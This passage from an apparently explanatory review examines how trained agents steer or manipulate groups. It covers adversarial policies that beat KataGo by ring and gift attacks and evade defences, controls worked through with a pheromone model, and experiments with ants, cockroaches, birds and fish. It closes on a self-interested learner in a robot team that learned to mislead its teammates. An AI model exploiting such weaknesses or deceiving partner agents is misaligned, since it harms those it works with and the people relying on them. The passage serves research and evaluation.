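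Hiding the opponent's stones would make Go unplayable, so Wang and colleagues needed another way to show that their adversary wasn't simply a better player than KataGo. They looked for a circle of results in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and weak humans beat the adversary. If the adversary beat KataGo through ordinary strength, it would beat the weak humans too.

They found such a circle. Their best adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play better than any human, but the adversary lost to a novice on the research team. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, points out that this comparison is weakened because the adversary plans by predicting its opponent's replies, and against the novice it was still predicting KataGo's. The team expected it to lose even with accurate predictions,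 because it transferred poorly to other versions of KataGo.

With an ant colony, the experimenter could run a similar check by having the learner forage alone. If it collects no more food than a single ant does, it can't have beaten the colony by being a better forager.

Wang and colleagues also tried the adversary on two other very strong programs that it had never trained against. It won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, so even these few wins suggest that the programs share a weakness.

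The adversary beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of connected stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Getting KataGo to build a particular shape is closer to steering than making a runner fall over is, but nothing suggests that KataGo has stopped playing to win. It misjudges the ring, and the adversary uses the ring only to make it lose.

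### Retraining the victim

If an adversary works by exploiting a weakness, training the victim against it should help. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against its adversary and then froze it again. The adversary's win rate fell from 86 to about 10 per cent, but the runner forgot how to play against a normal opponent. Training it against both reduced the forgetting, although the normal opponent's win rate still rose to 57 per cent.

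The researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, and they also beat the original runner. The original adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, but the new ones lay flat on the ground and tripped it. Hiding the opponent from the runner would not remove this obstacle. The masking result therefore applies to only one trained adversary, and an experimenter has to repeat the controls for every new learner, even one trained by the same method.

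Something similar happened in Go. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. Forbidding KataGo to pass when passing could still change the result stopped that adversary completely, but another round of training produced the adversary that captures rings. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which that attack was under way. An updated network then won all 50 test games against the ring-capturing adversary with little search. After more training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of its games against that network, even when the network searched much more deeply.

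Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' training of KataGo on ring positions, which had continued and expanded. In the second, an adversary and a version of KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case KataGo's usual design caused the weakness. They then trained adversaries against each defended program.

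| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
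| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't make the capture it needs in return, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. Both this attack and the separately trained adversary worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead. The adversary won only 4 per cent of games when the defended program searched 4,096 steps per move. The defences made attacks harder but did not prevent them. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any attack that stayed the same took fairly little compute. The program that had been through nine rounds usually beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, but the separately trained adversary needed less than 5 per cent of that program's training compute to find a new version of the ring attack.

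In 2026, KataGo's developers released their own transformer-based networks. According to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells analysis of Go games, the new networks are significantly stronger and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Greater strength does not guarantee resistance to these attacks, since KataGo was already stronger than any human when Wang and colleagues' adversary beat it. A fair test would require training a new adversary against the 2026 networks, because an old one might fail only because it was trained against a different opponent.

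## A worked example: turning a colony to another food source

A single fork in a path is enough to try these controls with numbers. Branch A leads to the colony's usual food source, and branch B leads to another source, next to a platform that smells like the nest. An ant that takes B picks up food, unloads it on the platform because its rule is to unload where it smells the nest, and goes home empty. The platform is the learner's site, and the learner scores a point for each unit of food that arrives there, whether an ant or the learner carries it. At any one time, the learner can either lay scent on B or carry food from the pile at the nest entrance to the platform.

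### The rule at the fork

The ants choose a branch by the formula of Deneubourg and his colleagues, which appeared earlier with h and a in place of k and n:

P(B) = (k + B)^n / [(k + A)^n + (k + B)^n]

P(B) is the probability that the next ant takes branch B, and A and B are the units of pheromone on each branch. As before, the constant is the attraction of a bare branch and sets how much pheromone it takes before the ants respond, and the exponent sets how sharply they respond.

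This example uses k = 20 and n = 2. *Ant Colony Optimization* (Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, 2006) reports that simulations with roughly these values fitted the bridge experiments on Argentine ants very well. *The Trail Less Traveled* (Lanan, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2012) gives the same values for that species, and k = 6 and n = 2 for the black garden ant.

The effect of setting k to 20 depends on how much scent an ant lays. Von Thienen (2016) reran the original simulations in *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behavior of ants*. In those simulations, an ant adds one unit each time it walks along a branch, so 20 units represent 20 crossings. In the model of Lanan and colleagues, an ant adds only 0.02 units per successful trip, and a tenth of the scent evaporates at every time step. With k = 20 and n = 2, their colonies spread almost evenly over four feeders, scoring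 0.026 on an asymmetry scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.604 when k = 0. An experimenter who copied k from one model and the amount of scent from the other could get a colony that hardly responds to trails.

The published values describe how colonies divide at a fork, and individual ants may follow a different rule. When von Thienen measured how Argentine ants responded to known amounts of pheromone on two scented trails, the best-fitting exponent was 1.06 and k was 0.02. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, tracked ants in an open arena and found that the ants turned in proportion to the difference in scent between their two sides, divided by the total. Simulated ants with this proportional response still came to favour one branch of a bridge, which carried about 70 per cent of the traffic, because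 random errors in their direction made the colony's response steeper.

Neither set of values fully reproduces how real colonies behave. When one branch was twice as long as the other, 13 of 14 real colonies sent more than 80 per cent of their ants down the short branch. In von Thienen's simulations, 65 per cent of colonies did so with the original values and 44 per cent with the measured ones. This mismatch doesn't matter for a scripted colony, whose ants follow whatever rule the experimenter writes, but it limits what we can learn about real ants from the example.

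### What 20 units can buy

When both branches are bare, adding 20 units to B raises P(B) from 0.50 to 40² / (20² + 40²) = 0.80. Adding the same amount raises P(B) much less once the ants have a trail on A.

| Units on A | Units on B | P(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 60 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 140 | 0.80 |

For P(B) to reach 0.80, k + B must be twice k + A, so B must hold 2A + 20 units. Each ant that takes A therefore raises the amount the learner needs on B by two units.

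An early lead also grows without the learner's help. With 20 units on B and none on A, about eight of the next ten ants take B and two take A. The branches then hold 28 units and 2 units, and P(B) rises to 0.83. Le Goff and Soulier (2014), in *Parameter estimation of a two-colored urn model class*, compare the process to drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. When n and k are both greater than 1, as here, one branch eventually wins. This happens slowly because each ant adds little scent compared with k.

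A learner that maximises its reward should therefore mark B first. Once the ants are maintaining the trail, further marks add less to its reward, and it can spend its time carrying food.

### When it is too late

How late the learner can start depends on how fast it lays scent compared with the whole colony. Suppose it adds one unit to B for every five ants that reach the fork, and that A already has 20 units when it begins. P(B) is then 0.20, so of the next five ants, four take A and one takes B on average. Those ants and the learner's mark raise A to 24 units and B to 2. k + A is now 44 and k + B is 22, so the learner has only held P(B) at exactly 0.20.

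If A starts with fewer than 20 units, the learner on average turns the colony to B. If A starts with more, P(B) settles at 0.10, where nine ants in ten reinforce A. Chance can still change the outcome of individual runs that start near 20 units, because a few ants going the same way make a large difference when there is little scent on the ground.

A learner stuck at 0.10 should give up marking. Its scent brings it half a unit of food on average in the time five ants take to pass. If it could carry one unit to the platform in that time, it would get twice as much by carrying. A well-trained learner that arrives late may therefore steal food, even though it would have steered the colony if it had arrived earlier.

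In principle, a learner that lays scent fast enough has no deadline. If we replace the ants' random choices with their averages, a learner that adds more than about 0.21 units per ant can overcome any lead, but this may take a very long time. Starting with 60 units on A and none on B, a learner that adds one unit for every two ants draws level after about 460 ants. With one unit for every four ants, it needs about 250,000 ants.

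Those figures assume that scent never evaporates. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) analysed a similar rule with decay in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* and found that early leads decide the outcome only when enough individuals are making choices. For two equal branches with k = 20 and n = 2, the ants must keep a total of more than 40 units on the ground for a lead to last. Below that, traffic drifts back toward an even split and the learner has to keep marking. If the ants keep 100 units on the ground, the colony settles with about 96 on one branch and 4 on the other. The learner would then need a burst of 92 units to draw level, and waiting longer would not increase that amount.

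Real colonies can get stuck in this way too. *Ant algorithms and stigmergy* (Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz, 2000) describes an experiment in which Argentine ants had used a long branch for 30 minutes before they got access to one half as long. The ants stayed on the long branch.

### Splitting the loss

The results in the next table are invented for illustration. The second and third rows show controls that carry food exactly as the trained learner does. One lays no scent, and the other lays as much as the trained learner but in random places. The last column excludes what the ants bring to the site without a learner, since a few of them take B anyway.

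| Run | Food delivered to the nest | Extra food that ants bring to the learner's site |
|---|---|---|
| No learner | 100 | 0 |
| Learner that takes food but leaves no marks | 85 | 0 |
| Sham learner that marks at random | 75 | 3 |
| Trained learner | 40 | 45 |

The trained learner costs the nest 60 units. Going down the table one row at a time splits this loss into three parts:

- competition: 100 − 85 = 15
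- stray marks: 85 − 75 = 10
- learned steering: 75 − 40 = 35

The 10 units for stray marks are the colony's loss from the same amount of scent when its placement isn't learned. They are easy to misread as a loss caused by the trained learner's stray marks, but the learner may not have laid any.

Ants bring 42 more units of food to the learner's site with the trained learner than with the sham, but the nest loses only 35 more. The gap arises because the sham's marks wasted 7 units' worth of foraging by leading ants to places with no food, while the trained learner wasted none. Of the trained learner's 60 extra units, it carried 15 itself and ants brought 45, so mediation is 75 per cent.

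### When the parts do not add up

Subtracting row by row assumes that theft costs the colony the same amount whether or not the learner also lays scent. To check, the experimenter needs one more run, in which the trained learner marks as usual but takes no food. If the nest then receives 55 units, theft costs 15 units without marks (100 − 85) and 15 with them (55 − 40), and the split is sound. In general, the interaction is

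interaction = N(neither) − N(theft) − N(marks) + N(both)

where N is the food delivered to the nest in each case. Here it is 100 − 85 − 55 + 40 = 0.

Now suppose that the learner takes its 15 units from the source on branch A instead of the pile at the nest, and that this source holds only 100 units. Without marks, the colony still ends up 15 units short. But when marks draw 45 trips to B, the 85 units left at A are more than enough for the other 55 trips. The nest then receives 55 units with or without the theft, and the interaction is 15.

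The split then depends on the order of subtraction. Subtracting theft first assigns 15 units to competition and 30 to marks, while subtracting marks first assigns all 45 to marks. Averaging the two orders gives 7.5 for competition and 37.5 for marks, but that is only a convention. Reporting all four results is more informative.

Effects can also strengthen each other. In many models, including the one by Grüter and colleagues, only ants that have fed lay scent. A learner that empties the source on A would therefore stop the ants from renewing their trail there, making it easier to draw them to B. Theft alone might cause a loss of 15 units and marks alone a loss of 25, but the two together a loss of 60. The extra 20 units can't be attributed to either one alone, because the theft also helps steer the ants.

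### Changing the target and training again

Changing the target requires a third branch, C, with its own food source and platform. The rule gains a term for C, so an ant takes each branch with probability one third when all three are bare. Every run should include C, even those without a learner, because an extra option changes how the colony behaves. Nicolis and colleagues found that the more options there are, the more traffic is needed for an early lead to persist.

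Suppose that learners rewarded for food at B bring an extra 41 units to B and 1 to C, while learners rewarded for food at C bring an extra 3 to B and 37 to C. B gains 38 units from being the target (41 − 3) and C gains 36 (37 − 1), so the average shift is 37 units per run.

All these figures should be averages over several learners, each trained from a different random starting point. Suppose the experimenter trains ten learners for target B, tests each in 1,000 runs, and compares each with its own sham. In this invented example, the losses due to learned steering are 41, 38, 44, 36, 40, 5, 39, 42, 37 and 28 units. They average 35, and the usual 95 per cent interval, calculated from the variation among the ten learners, runs from about 27 to 43.

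The learner that scored 5 probably learned to carry food and little else. Its score belongs in the average because part of the question is whether training reliably produces steering. An experimenter who trained only one learner might have concluded either that colonies can't be steered or that training always works, depending on which learner they got.

Runs with the same learner share its policy, so treating the 10,000 test runs as independent would make the interval far too narrow. A single long run is no better, because Le Goff and Soulier prove that nobody can reliably estimate k and n from one run, even an infinitely long one. They used many separate runs and found the uncertainty by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the estimate each time. Here, the experimenter would draw ten learners at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and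 average their results. The middle 95 per cent of several thousand such averages gives an interval that relies less on the results following a bell curve, which is useful when one learner is so far from the rest.

The result would count as manipulation if the experimenter had required mediation of at least 50 per cent and an interval for steering that excludes zero. Food reaches the learner's site through the ants, the destination follows the reward, and the nest loses food. The result would not count as deception under the working test, because the scent on B leads to real food. The experimenter, not the learner, added the misleading nest smell to the platform.

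### Other patterns

The same loss of 60 units can have different causes. In every row of this table, which is also invented, the nest receives 100 units without a learner and 40 with the trained one. "Site" means extra food that ants bring to the learner's site.

| Pattern | Nest, learner without marks | Nest, sham | Site, sham | Site, trained learner | Shift when the target changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
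| Learned steering | 85 | 75 | 3 | 45 | 37 |
| Competition | 42 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flooding with pheromone | 85 | 44 | 38 | 40 | 0 |
| Disruption | 85 | 75 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed trail to B | 85 | 75 | 3 | 45 | 0 |

In the competition row, nearly all of the loss occurs before the learner lays any scent, and the ants bring nothing extra to the learner's site.

Flooding is easier to mistake for steering, because it brings the learner's site almost as much food as steering does. Under the choice rule, only 6 per cent of ants take B when A has 60 units of scent and B has none. If a learner adds 1,000 units to both branches, A's 60-unit lead has little effect and 47 per cent take B. The learner's site gets much more food, although the scent does not favour B. A sham with the same amount of scent does nearly as well.

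In the disruption row, the trained learner does far more damage than the sham, so it has learned something, but the missing food doesn't reach its site. It may, for example, have learned to lead ants into a corner, as a learner rewarded for the colony's failure might.

The last row differs from learned steering only in the final column, because these learners mark B even when the reward is at C.

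Before concluding from the competition pattern that the learner can't steer the ants, the experimenter should train new learners that start while both branches are bare, and see whether the pattern changes. If the ants had more than 20 units on A when a slow learner arrived, carrying food may have been its best option.

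## Judging the experiments on colonies, flocks and insect groups

Researchers have put false ants, robots and trained agents among larger groups of ants, cockroaches, birds and fish, some simulated and some alive. None of the studies below ran the full set of controls, but most ran one or two, and readers can often work out from the published settings what a missing control would have shown.

### Starving a colony with false trails

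Aswale and colleagues tried to starve a simulated colony of 1,024 ants by turning some of them into "detractors", which move like the others but lay food pheromone without having found food. Detractors start in the middle of the nest, facing the food, and begin laying pheromone after 100 steps. Each new mark is weaker than the last, as with ordinary ants.

The first version of the attack failed after roughly 10,000 of the run's 50,000 steps because the detractors' marks had become too weak. The researchers then added "refill logic", which returns a detractor to full strength whenever it happens to enter the nest. Detractors also follow food scent, including each other's, so they gradually collected around the nest, refilled often and surrounded it with scent at maximum strength. The other ants circled inside this ring until their own home scent had evaporated.

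The refill gives detractors a large advantage near the nest, where a genuine trail is weakest. The food lies about 740 units from the edge of the nest and an ant covers 0.8 units per step, so a successful forager needs more than 900 steps to get home. By then its marks have a strength of about 0.1, while a detractor that has just refilled lays marks with a strength of 1,000 in the same place. The maximum strength is the same for detractors and ordinary ants.

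The researchers varied the share of detractors and the rate at which false scent evaporates, and ran each combination 20 times.

| Detractors | Evaporation of false scent | Food delivered per ordinary ant |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.74 |
| 4 (0.39%) | Never | About 5% of normal |
| 32 (3.13%) | Same as genuine scent | 0.14 |
| 128 (12.5%) | 5 times as fast | 0.12 |
| 512 (50%) | Never | 0.02 |

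With 32 detractors, 13 per cent of the ordinary ants delivered any food, and they did so in the first fifth of the run. Most of them got stuck in the false scent as soon as they returned to the nest.

If false scent evaporates more than about five times as fast as genuine scent, only a large share of detractors can do any harm, probably because they have to keep renewing the ring. A run lasts 800 simulated seconds, and a mark of 1,000 units normally loses one unit per second, so it outlasts the run. At five times that rate, it is gone after a quarter of the run.

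As a defence, the researchers gave the ordinary ants a third scent, the cautionary pheromone. Each ant has a patience counter that runs down while it follows a food trail without finding food, and the lower the counter, the stronger the warning scent it lays. With the best setting, the warning starts at about 82 units and rises to 1,000 as patience runs out. Ants ignore any cell where the warning is stronger than the food scent. Against 32 detractors, the defence raised deliveries from 0.14 to more than 8 units per ant, still well short of the normal 21.74. Ants did worse with too much patience, or with so little that they also gave up on genuine trails. The defence failed completely when half the colony were detractors whose scent never evaporated, because the warnings did evaporate.

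The defence also serves as an unintended control. It changes only how the other ants respond, leaving the detractors and their scent unchanged, and it recovers more than a third of the lost food. At least that much of the loss therefore probably came from the other ants following their own rule. The true share is likely much higher. Making the false scent fade faster also removed most of the harm, and four ants could hardly have kept a thousand others from their food in any other way.

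The attack therefore meets the conditions of mediation, cost and false signalling. It fails on redirection, because ants that circle the nest serve no goal except the researchers' aim of starving them. Aswale and colleagues describe a more complete version in nature, where some slave-making ants release a scent that their victims respond to as an alarm, then steal the pupae while the colony scatters. The simulated detractors steal nothing, and they follow a script with a single aim, so there is no target dependence to test. The researchers left attacks that involve learning for future work.

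### Trained agents among three hundred ants

Pitteri, Guizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents*, did train their intruders. Their population is 300 rule-based ants on a grid of 32 by 32 squares whose opposite edges join up. At each step an ant moves to one of the eight neighbouring squares and leaves 0.01 units of scent there, and 1.5 per cent of all scent evaporates. A square with σ units of scent attracts ants in proportion to

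attraction = (1 + σ / (1 + δσ))^β

multiplied by a weight that favours walking straight on. A higher β makes the ants respond more sharply, and a higher δ dulls their response to strong scent. The researchers tried 42 combinations of the two. Insensitive ants wander at random, very sensitive ones bunch up in small clusters, and those in between form a network of thin trails.

After 200 steps, 30 trained agents join the ants and stay for the remaining 1,000 steps. They share one policy, a neural network whose inputs are the agent's own heading and the scent, ants and other trained agents in the surrounding 9 by 9 squares. The agents affect the ants only by leaving scent. An agent's reward is highest when it stands on a long, thin, unbranched trail that holds most of the nearby scent and ants.

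The researchers called a setting ordered if two measures, which run from −1 to 1, both exceeded 0.8. One measures how unevenly the scent is spread. The other is the share of ants on squares with more scent than average, minus the share on the remaining squares. Of the 42 settings, 13 were ordered without the trained agents and 28 with them.

A separate score measures trail quality. It subtracts a penalty for each connected patch of scent, with the smallest penalty for an unbranched chain, and adds credit when scent and ants are concentrated on the trails. A perfect trail scores 0, and many scattered patches score far lower. In the researchers' simulations, trails appeared at scores above about −1.6.

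| Agents added to the 300 ants | Average trail score |
|---|---|
| None | −5.99 |
| 30 that release as much scent as trained agents but move like ants | −3.63 |
| 30 trained agents | −1.43 |

The second row is a sham control, which accounts for 2.36 of the 4.56 points of improvement. Learned movement accounts for the other 2.20. The sham agents pulled the ants into dense clusters, so the trails must come from how the trained agents move.

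The trained agents needed very strong scent to get this result. Each releases 1 unit, a hundred times an ant's 0.01, so 30 of them release ten times as much as all 300 ants together. (The supplement gives the per-agent ratio as ten in one place, which doesn't match the stated amounts.) With δ at 0.3 and β at 4.5, an ant's mark makes an unmarked square about 5 per cent more attractive, while a trained agent's mark makes it 13 times as attractive.

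This casts doubt on the comparison of 28 ordered settings with 13, because Pitteri and colleagues do not give a count for the sham agents. Their paper does include a formula for where order should begin, which is where β exceeds

1 + 1/s + 2δ + δs + δ²s

with s standing for the average scent per square. The ants alone keep s at about 0.2, and 30 strong emitters raise it to about 2.1. Putting these two values into the formula gives 15 ordered settings for the ants alone and 34 with the extra scent. The formula assumes an endless colony in which every agent obeys the ants' rule, so it describes the sham agents better than the trained ones. Even so, it suggests that scent alone could have produced most or all of the increase in order. What training clearly added is the shape of the trails.

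The researchers repeated the training ten times. Seven of the resulting policies worked about equally well, two sometimes failed to form trails, and one never formed any. Policies trained on a single combination of β and δ had nearly the same average score, −1.44, when tested on all 42 combinations. The researchers also varied the number of agents using these policies, which was originally 30. Fifteen were enough to form trails, ten came close to the threshold on average, five were too few, and 60 brought no significant improvement. Fifteen agents still release five times as much scent as the whole colony, so this test does not show that a weak minority is enough.

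Control broke down when the ants were least sensitive (β = 3.5, δ = 0.8). The trained agents still produced a sharply defined trail, but the ants did not stay on it. Only about four ants in ten stood on squares with above-average scent, compared with about six in ten when the trained agents were absent. The researchers attribute the drop to the shape of the scent, which spreads thinly over the grid when there are no trained agents, so ants wandering at random keep crossing it.

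That failure is good evidence of mediation, because the agents and their scent were the same as in the other settings, and the effect on the ants disappeared when the ants' response became weak. It also shows that the ants' positions are better evidence of an effect on the colony than the location of the scent, since the trained agents can draw a trail by themselves. With δ at 0.3 and β at 4.5, the share of ants on squares with above-average scent rose from about 65 to 96 per cent.

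By the working test, the study shows redirection and probably high mediation. But the researchers rewarded the agents for organising the ants, so the result shows only that a colony can be steered. They used only one objective, so target dependence is untested. The agents also could not have harmed the colony, because this model has no nest and no food. If the ants have an ascribed goal, it is to form trails, which the researchers value because trail networks can recover after a disturbance and grow from weak beginnings. The trained agents helped the ants form trails. A test of manipulation would have to add food and a bare target, and limit the agents to an ant's 0.01 units of scent.

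### Robots among cockroaches

Unlike simulated ants in an empty grid, live cockroaches have preferences that an experimenter can measure beforehand. In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) offered groups of American cockroaches two shelters in a round arena one metre across. The insects slightly prefer the darker shelter, but they choose as a group because each stays longer in company. A cockroach alone under the lighter shelter had a 6.6 per cent chance of leaving in any second and stayed 15 seconds on average. With six cockroaches there, the chance fell to 0.3 per cent and the average stay rose to more than five minutes. Early arrivals therefore hold later ones in place, much as early scent marks do for ants.

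When groups of 16 cockroaches settled on one of two shelters, they chose the darker one in 73 per cent of trials and the lighter one in 27 per cent. The researchers replaced four of the 16 with small robots wrapped in paper that carried the smell of male cockroaches at its natural concentration. The robots followed the same rule as the insects, including the tendency to stay in company, but with the preference for darkness reversed. The mixed groups that settled chose the lighter shelter in 61 per cent of trials. In the other 39 per cent, the robots ended up in the darker shelter with the cockroaches.

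Several details support the view that the robots worked through the insects' social response. Cockroaches paid attention to a robot without the smell for 2.5 seconds on average, to a robot with it for 7.5 seconds, and to another cockroach for 9.5 seconds. When the researchers left a motionless scented robot under one shelter and an unscented one under the other, more than 66 per cent of trials ended with at least eight of ten cockroaches beside the scented robot. The robots also can't have kept cockroaches out of the dark shelter by filling it, because it has room for about 30 cockroaches, and the 12 insects and four robots, which each take up two places, need only 20.

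But the researchers don't report the most useful masking test, in which unscented robots with a preference for light take part in the choice. The evidence that the outcome depends on the robots' preference is also incomplete. Robots that preferred the dark took part only in trials with two equally dark shelters, where the mixed groups settled on one in 28 of 30 trials and favoured neither. Without trials of such robots in the unequal arena, it is hard to rule out that any four robots would have weakened the group's preference. Robots that only made the choice more random would push the figure for the lighter shelter toward 50 per cent, and with only 22 decided trials, the observed 61 per cent is not clearly different from that. The researchers' simulations offer some reassurance, since they predicted 60 per cent for robots that prefer light.

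Following the robots did the cockroaches little harm. Light under the two shelters measured 75 and 100 lux, compared with 355 in the open, so the cockroaches that followed still got a fairly dark place and plenty of company. The smell does count as a false signal under the working test, because it normally indicates a cockroach and there was none inside the scented paper. The parasitic ant queens described earlier use the same trick to gain a nest, but the robots gained nothing from it, and they neither learned nor had a reward.

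### Turning a flock

Genter and Stone (2014), in *Influencing a Flock via Ad Hoc Teamwork*, ask how a few robotic birds could protect a migrating flock by turning it away from an airport or a wind farm. In their simulation, the researchers control ten per cent of a flock of 200 and try to get all the other birds to face in a chosen direction. Each of those other birds takes the average heading of the birds within ten units of it.

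The obvious way for these agents to turn the flock toward a target heading is to face that way themselves. Genter and Stone compared this with a planner that uses the flock's rule. At every step, each agent predicts how its neighbours would respond to 50 different headings and picks the one that would bring them closest to the target. Suppose a bird has two neighbours, one of them an agent and the other heading 40 degrees to the right of the target. The bird turns to the average of their headings, so it ends up 20 degrees to the right if the agent faces the target, but on target if the agent faces 40 degrees to the left.

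The planner turned the whole flock in 26 steps on average, compared with 34 for agents that simply faced the target. With 5 per cent of the flock under control, the averages were 49 and 68 steps. The planner's advantage was not statistically significant in a flock of 100, where the birds were too spread out to affect each other much. In another test, the flock followed the agents through four changes of direction, so the behaviour is clearly target-dependent. Mediation is complete because a bird in this model reacts only to its neighbours' headings.

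This kind of redirection takes very little skill. *Influencing Flock Formation in Low-Density Settings* (2018) recounts a proof that, in a world whose edges join up, even one agent that never changes its heading will eventually get every bird to adopt that heading. The planner's extra speed is therefore better evidence of competence than the fact that the flock turned.

Genter and Stone's agents plan with full knowledge of the rule, whereas a learner would have to discover how the flock responds. In *Learning to flock through reinforcement*, Durve, Peruani and Celani (2019) put one learner among 200 birds that follow a version of the Vicsek model, the standard physics model in which particles move at constant speed and turn toward their neighbours' average heading. The learner received a penalty of 1 whenever it had fewer neighbours than a step before. It lost neighbours in half of all steps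 at first and in about a tenth after training. It learned to keep them by following exactly the same rule as the other birds.

In this experiment, a self-interested learner apparently could have steered a fixed population but did not. However, the training method made any other result unlikely. It estimated only the penalty at the next step, which amounts to a discount factor of zero, and any benefit from turning a flock would come later. Testing whether steering is ever the better way to stay with the flock would require repeating the experiment with a learner that considers later steps, and perhaps with more than one learner, since each bird has about six neighbours at a time.

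A longer horizon may still not be enough. In *An effective control of large systems of active particles* (2025), Klepach, Nuzhin and colleagues trained a leader to guide a crowd of Vicsek-like particles out of danger. Straightforward reinforcement learning gave suboptimal results, even with advanced networks. They got a reliable evacuation only when they combined reinforcement learning with artificial forces acting on the system.

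### Leading live fish from a screen

Shibayama and Kawashima (2026), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Closed-loop Guidance of Fish Schools*, trained a virtual fish in simulation and then used it, without further learning, to lead live rummy-nose tetras. The virtual fish appeared on a display behind the tank as either one image or a formation of four. A camera tracked the school, and the policy set the virtual fish's next movement. Every 90 steps, the researchers switched which side of the tank it should lead the school to.

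Tetras explore, and sometimes swim to the target side without the agent's influence. Rewarding the agent for the school's position would therefore sometimes reward it for doing nothing, a problem for any experiment with a wandering population. Shibayama and Kawashima instead rewarded the agent for its own progress toward the target, weighted at 70 per cent, and for staying close to the school, weighted at 30 per cent. The agent can earn both in full only if the school comes along. In simulation, where the school ignored the agent much of the time, this mixture worked better than a reward for the school's position. In the live tests, the researchers still judged success by where the school was rather than by the agent's own movements.

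The effect on live fish was real but small. With five fish and the formation of four images, the school's average position was about 2.3 centimetres from the middle of a 39-centimetre tank, toward the target. With eight fish it was about 1.4 centimetres. Two or three separately controlled virtual fish did no better than the fixed formation. The school shifted each time the target changed sides and showed no obvious sign of getting used to the images, although live fish could in principle learn to ignore them.

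A display outside the tank can't push a fish, take its food or occupy its space, so it can only influence the fish through what they perceive. Two weaker versions of the signal, images at 0.6 times the size of a real fish and larger images on a black background, had no detectable effect, which fits an influence that depends on what the fish can see. The study lacks a sham control, such as a formation of the same size that swims from side to side without reacting to the school, so it can't rule out that any fish-like shape moving toward the target would produce part of the effect.

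### What separates steering from manipulation

The table applies the working test to the five studies in which the intruders changed what a group did.

| Study | Did the intruders learn? | Redirection | Mediation | Target dependence | Cost | False signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aswale and colleagues, ants | No | No | High | Not tested | Yes | Yes |
| Pitteri and colleagues, ants | Yes | Yes | Probably high | Not tested | None possible | No |
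| Halloy and colleagues, cockroaches | No | Probably | Probably high | Partly tested | Slight | Yes |
| Genter and Stone, birds | No, they planned | Yes | Complete | Yes | None possible | No |
| Shibayama and Kawashima, fish | Yes | Yes, weakly | Complete | Yes | None evident | Yes |

The experiments on cockroaches and birds use the same method as the false trail, in which a few intruders produce a cue and the group responds by its own rule. Most readers would still hesitate to say that anybody wronged the animals. Genter and Stone's planner even has its agents face away from the target when that turns the neighbours faster. It takes the target direction as an input, so the program that steers birds around a wind farm would steer them into it if somebody typed in a different angle, with no change in the agents' method or the birds' response. Only the cost condition separates the two cases,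 and it depends on where the birds were going and what awaits them.

The simulated birds, though, start with random headings and have no destination to miss. The ants that Pitteri and colleagues used also have no food to bring home. "None possible" in the table therefore describes a limit of the models and is not evidence that the agents are harmless. It would be easy to change the models so that harm is possible. Genter and Stone mention earlier models in which some members of a group prefer a particular direction. An experimenter could add such members to the flock, count how many birds reach the preferred place, and then reward a learner for leading them elsewhere.

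Of the four studies that show redirection, the cockroach study comes closest to manipulation, because a false smell helped bring the insects to a place where they would rather not be. Arguably, the smell did them no harm. Cockroaches get shelter and company by staying near other cockroaches, and these insects got both. A false food trail, by contrast, defeats the purpose for which ants follow trails. On this view, a false signal matters only when it makes the rule that responds to it fail. That would also clear the virtual fish, and it is probably the better reading of "false" for judging harm. The working test separates whether a signal is false from whether it does harm, so an experimenter can report that the robots passed for cockroaches without first deciding whether 25 lux of extra light is an injury.

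## Judging learners rewarded only for their own gain: robot teams and simulated markets

Researchers built or trained almost every intruder in those experiments to move a group. One exception was the flock learner, which lost points when it lost neighbours and learned to follow the other birds. But in two other experiments, one with a team of simulated robots and one with a simulated stock market, a learner rewarded only for its own gain came to mislead the agents around it.

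### One self-interested member in a robot team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of simulated robots to divide up work on a grid. In the main task, six robots explore a map of 24 by 24 squares, 40 per cent of which are obstacles. A robot earns one point for each square it is the first to enter. It sees only its surroundings and the squares it has covered, so the robots have to communicate to avoid covering the same ground twice.

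Their shared message channel has no fixed vocabulary. At each step, a neural network in each robot turns what the robot observes into a list of numbers, which goes to every robot within range and can be relayed further. A second network combines the incoming messages with the robot's own, and a third turns the result into a probability for each move. The numbers gain meaning during training, which reinforces a robot's actions if they raise any robot's reward.

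Blumenkamp and Prorok then froze the team and replaced one member with a learner that scored only for squares it covered itself. Training changed the learner's weights in the direction

average of A · Σ ∇ log π_j(a_j)

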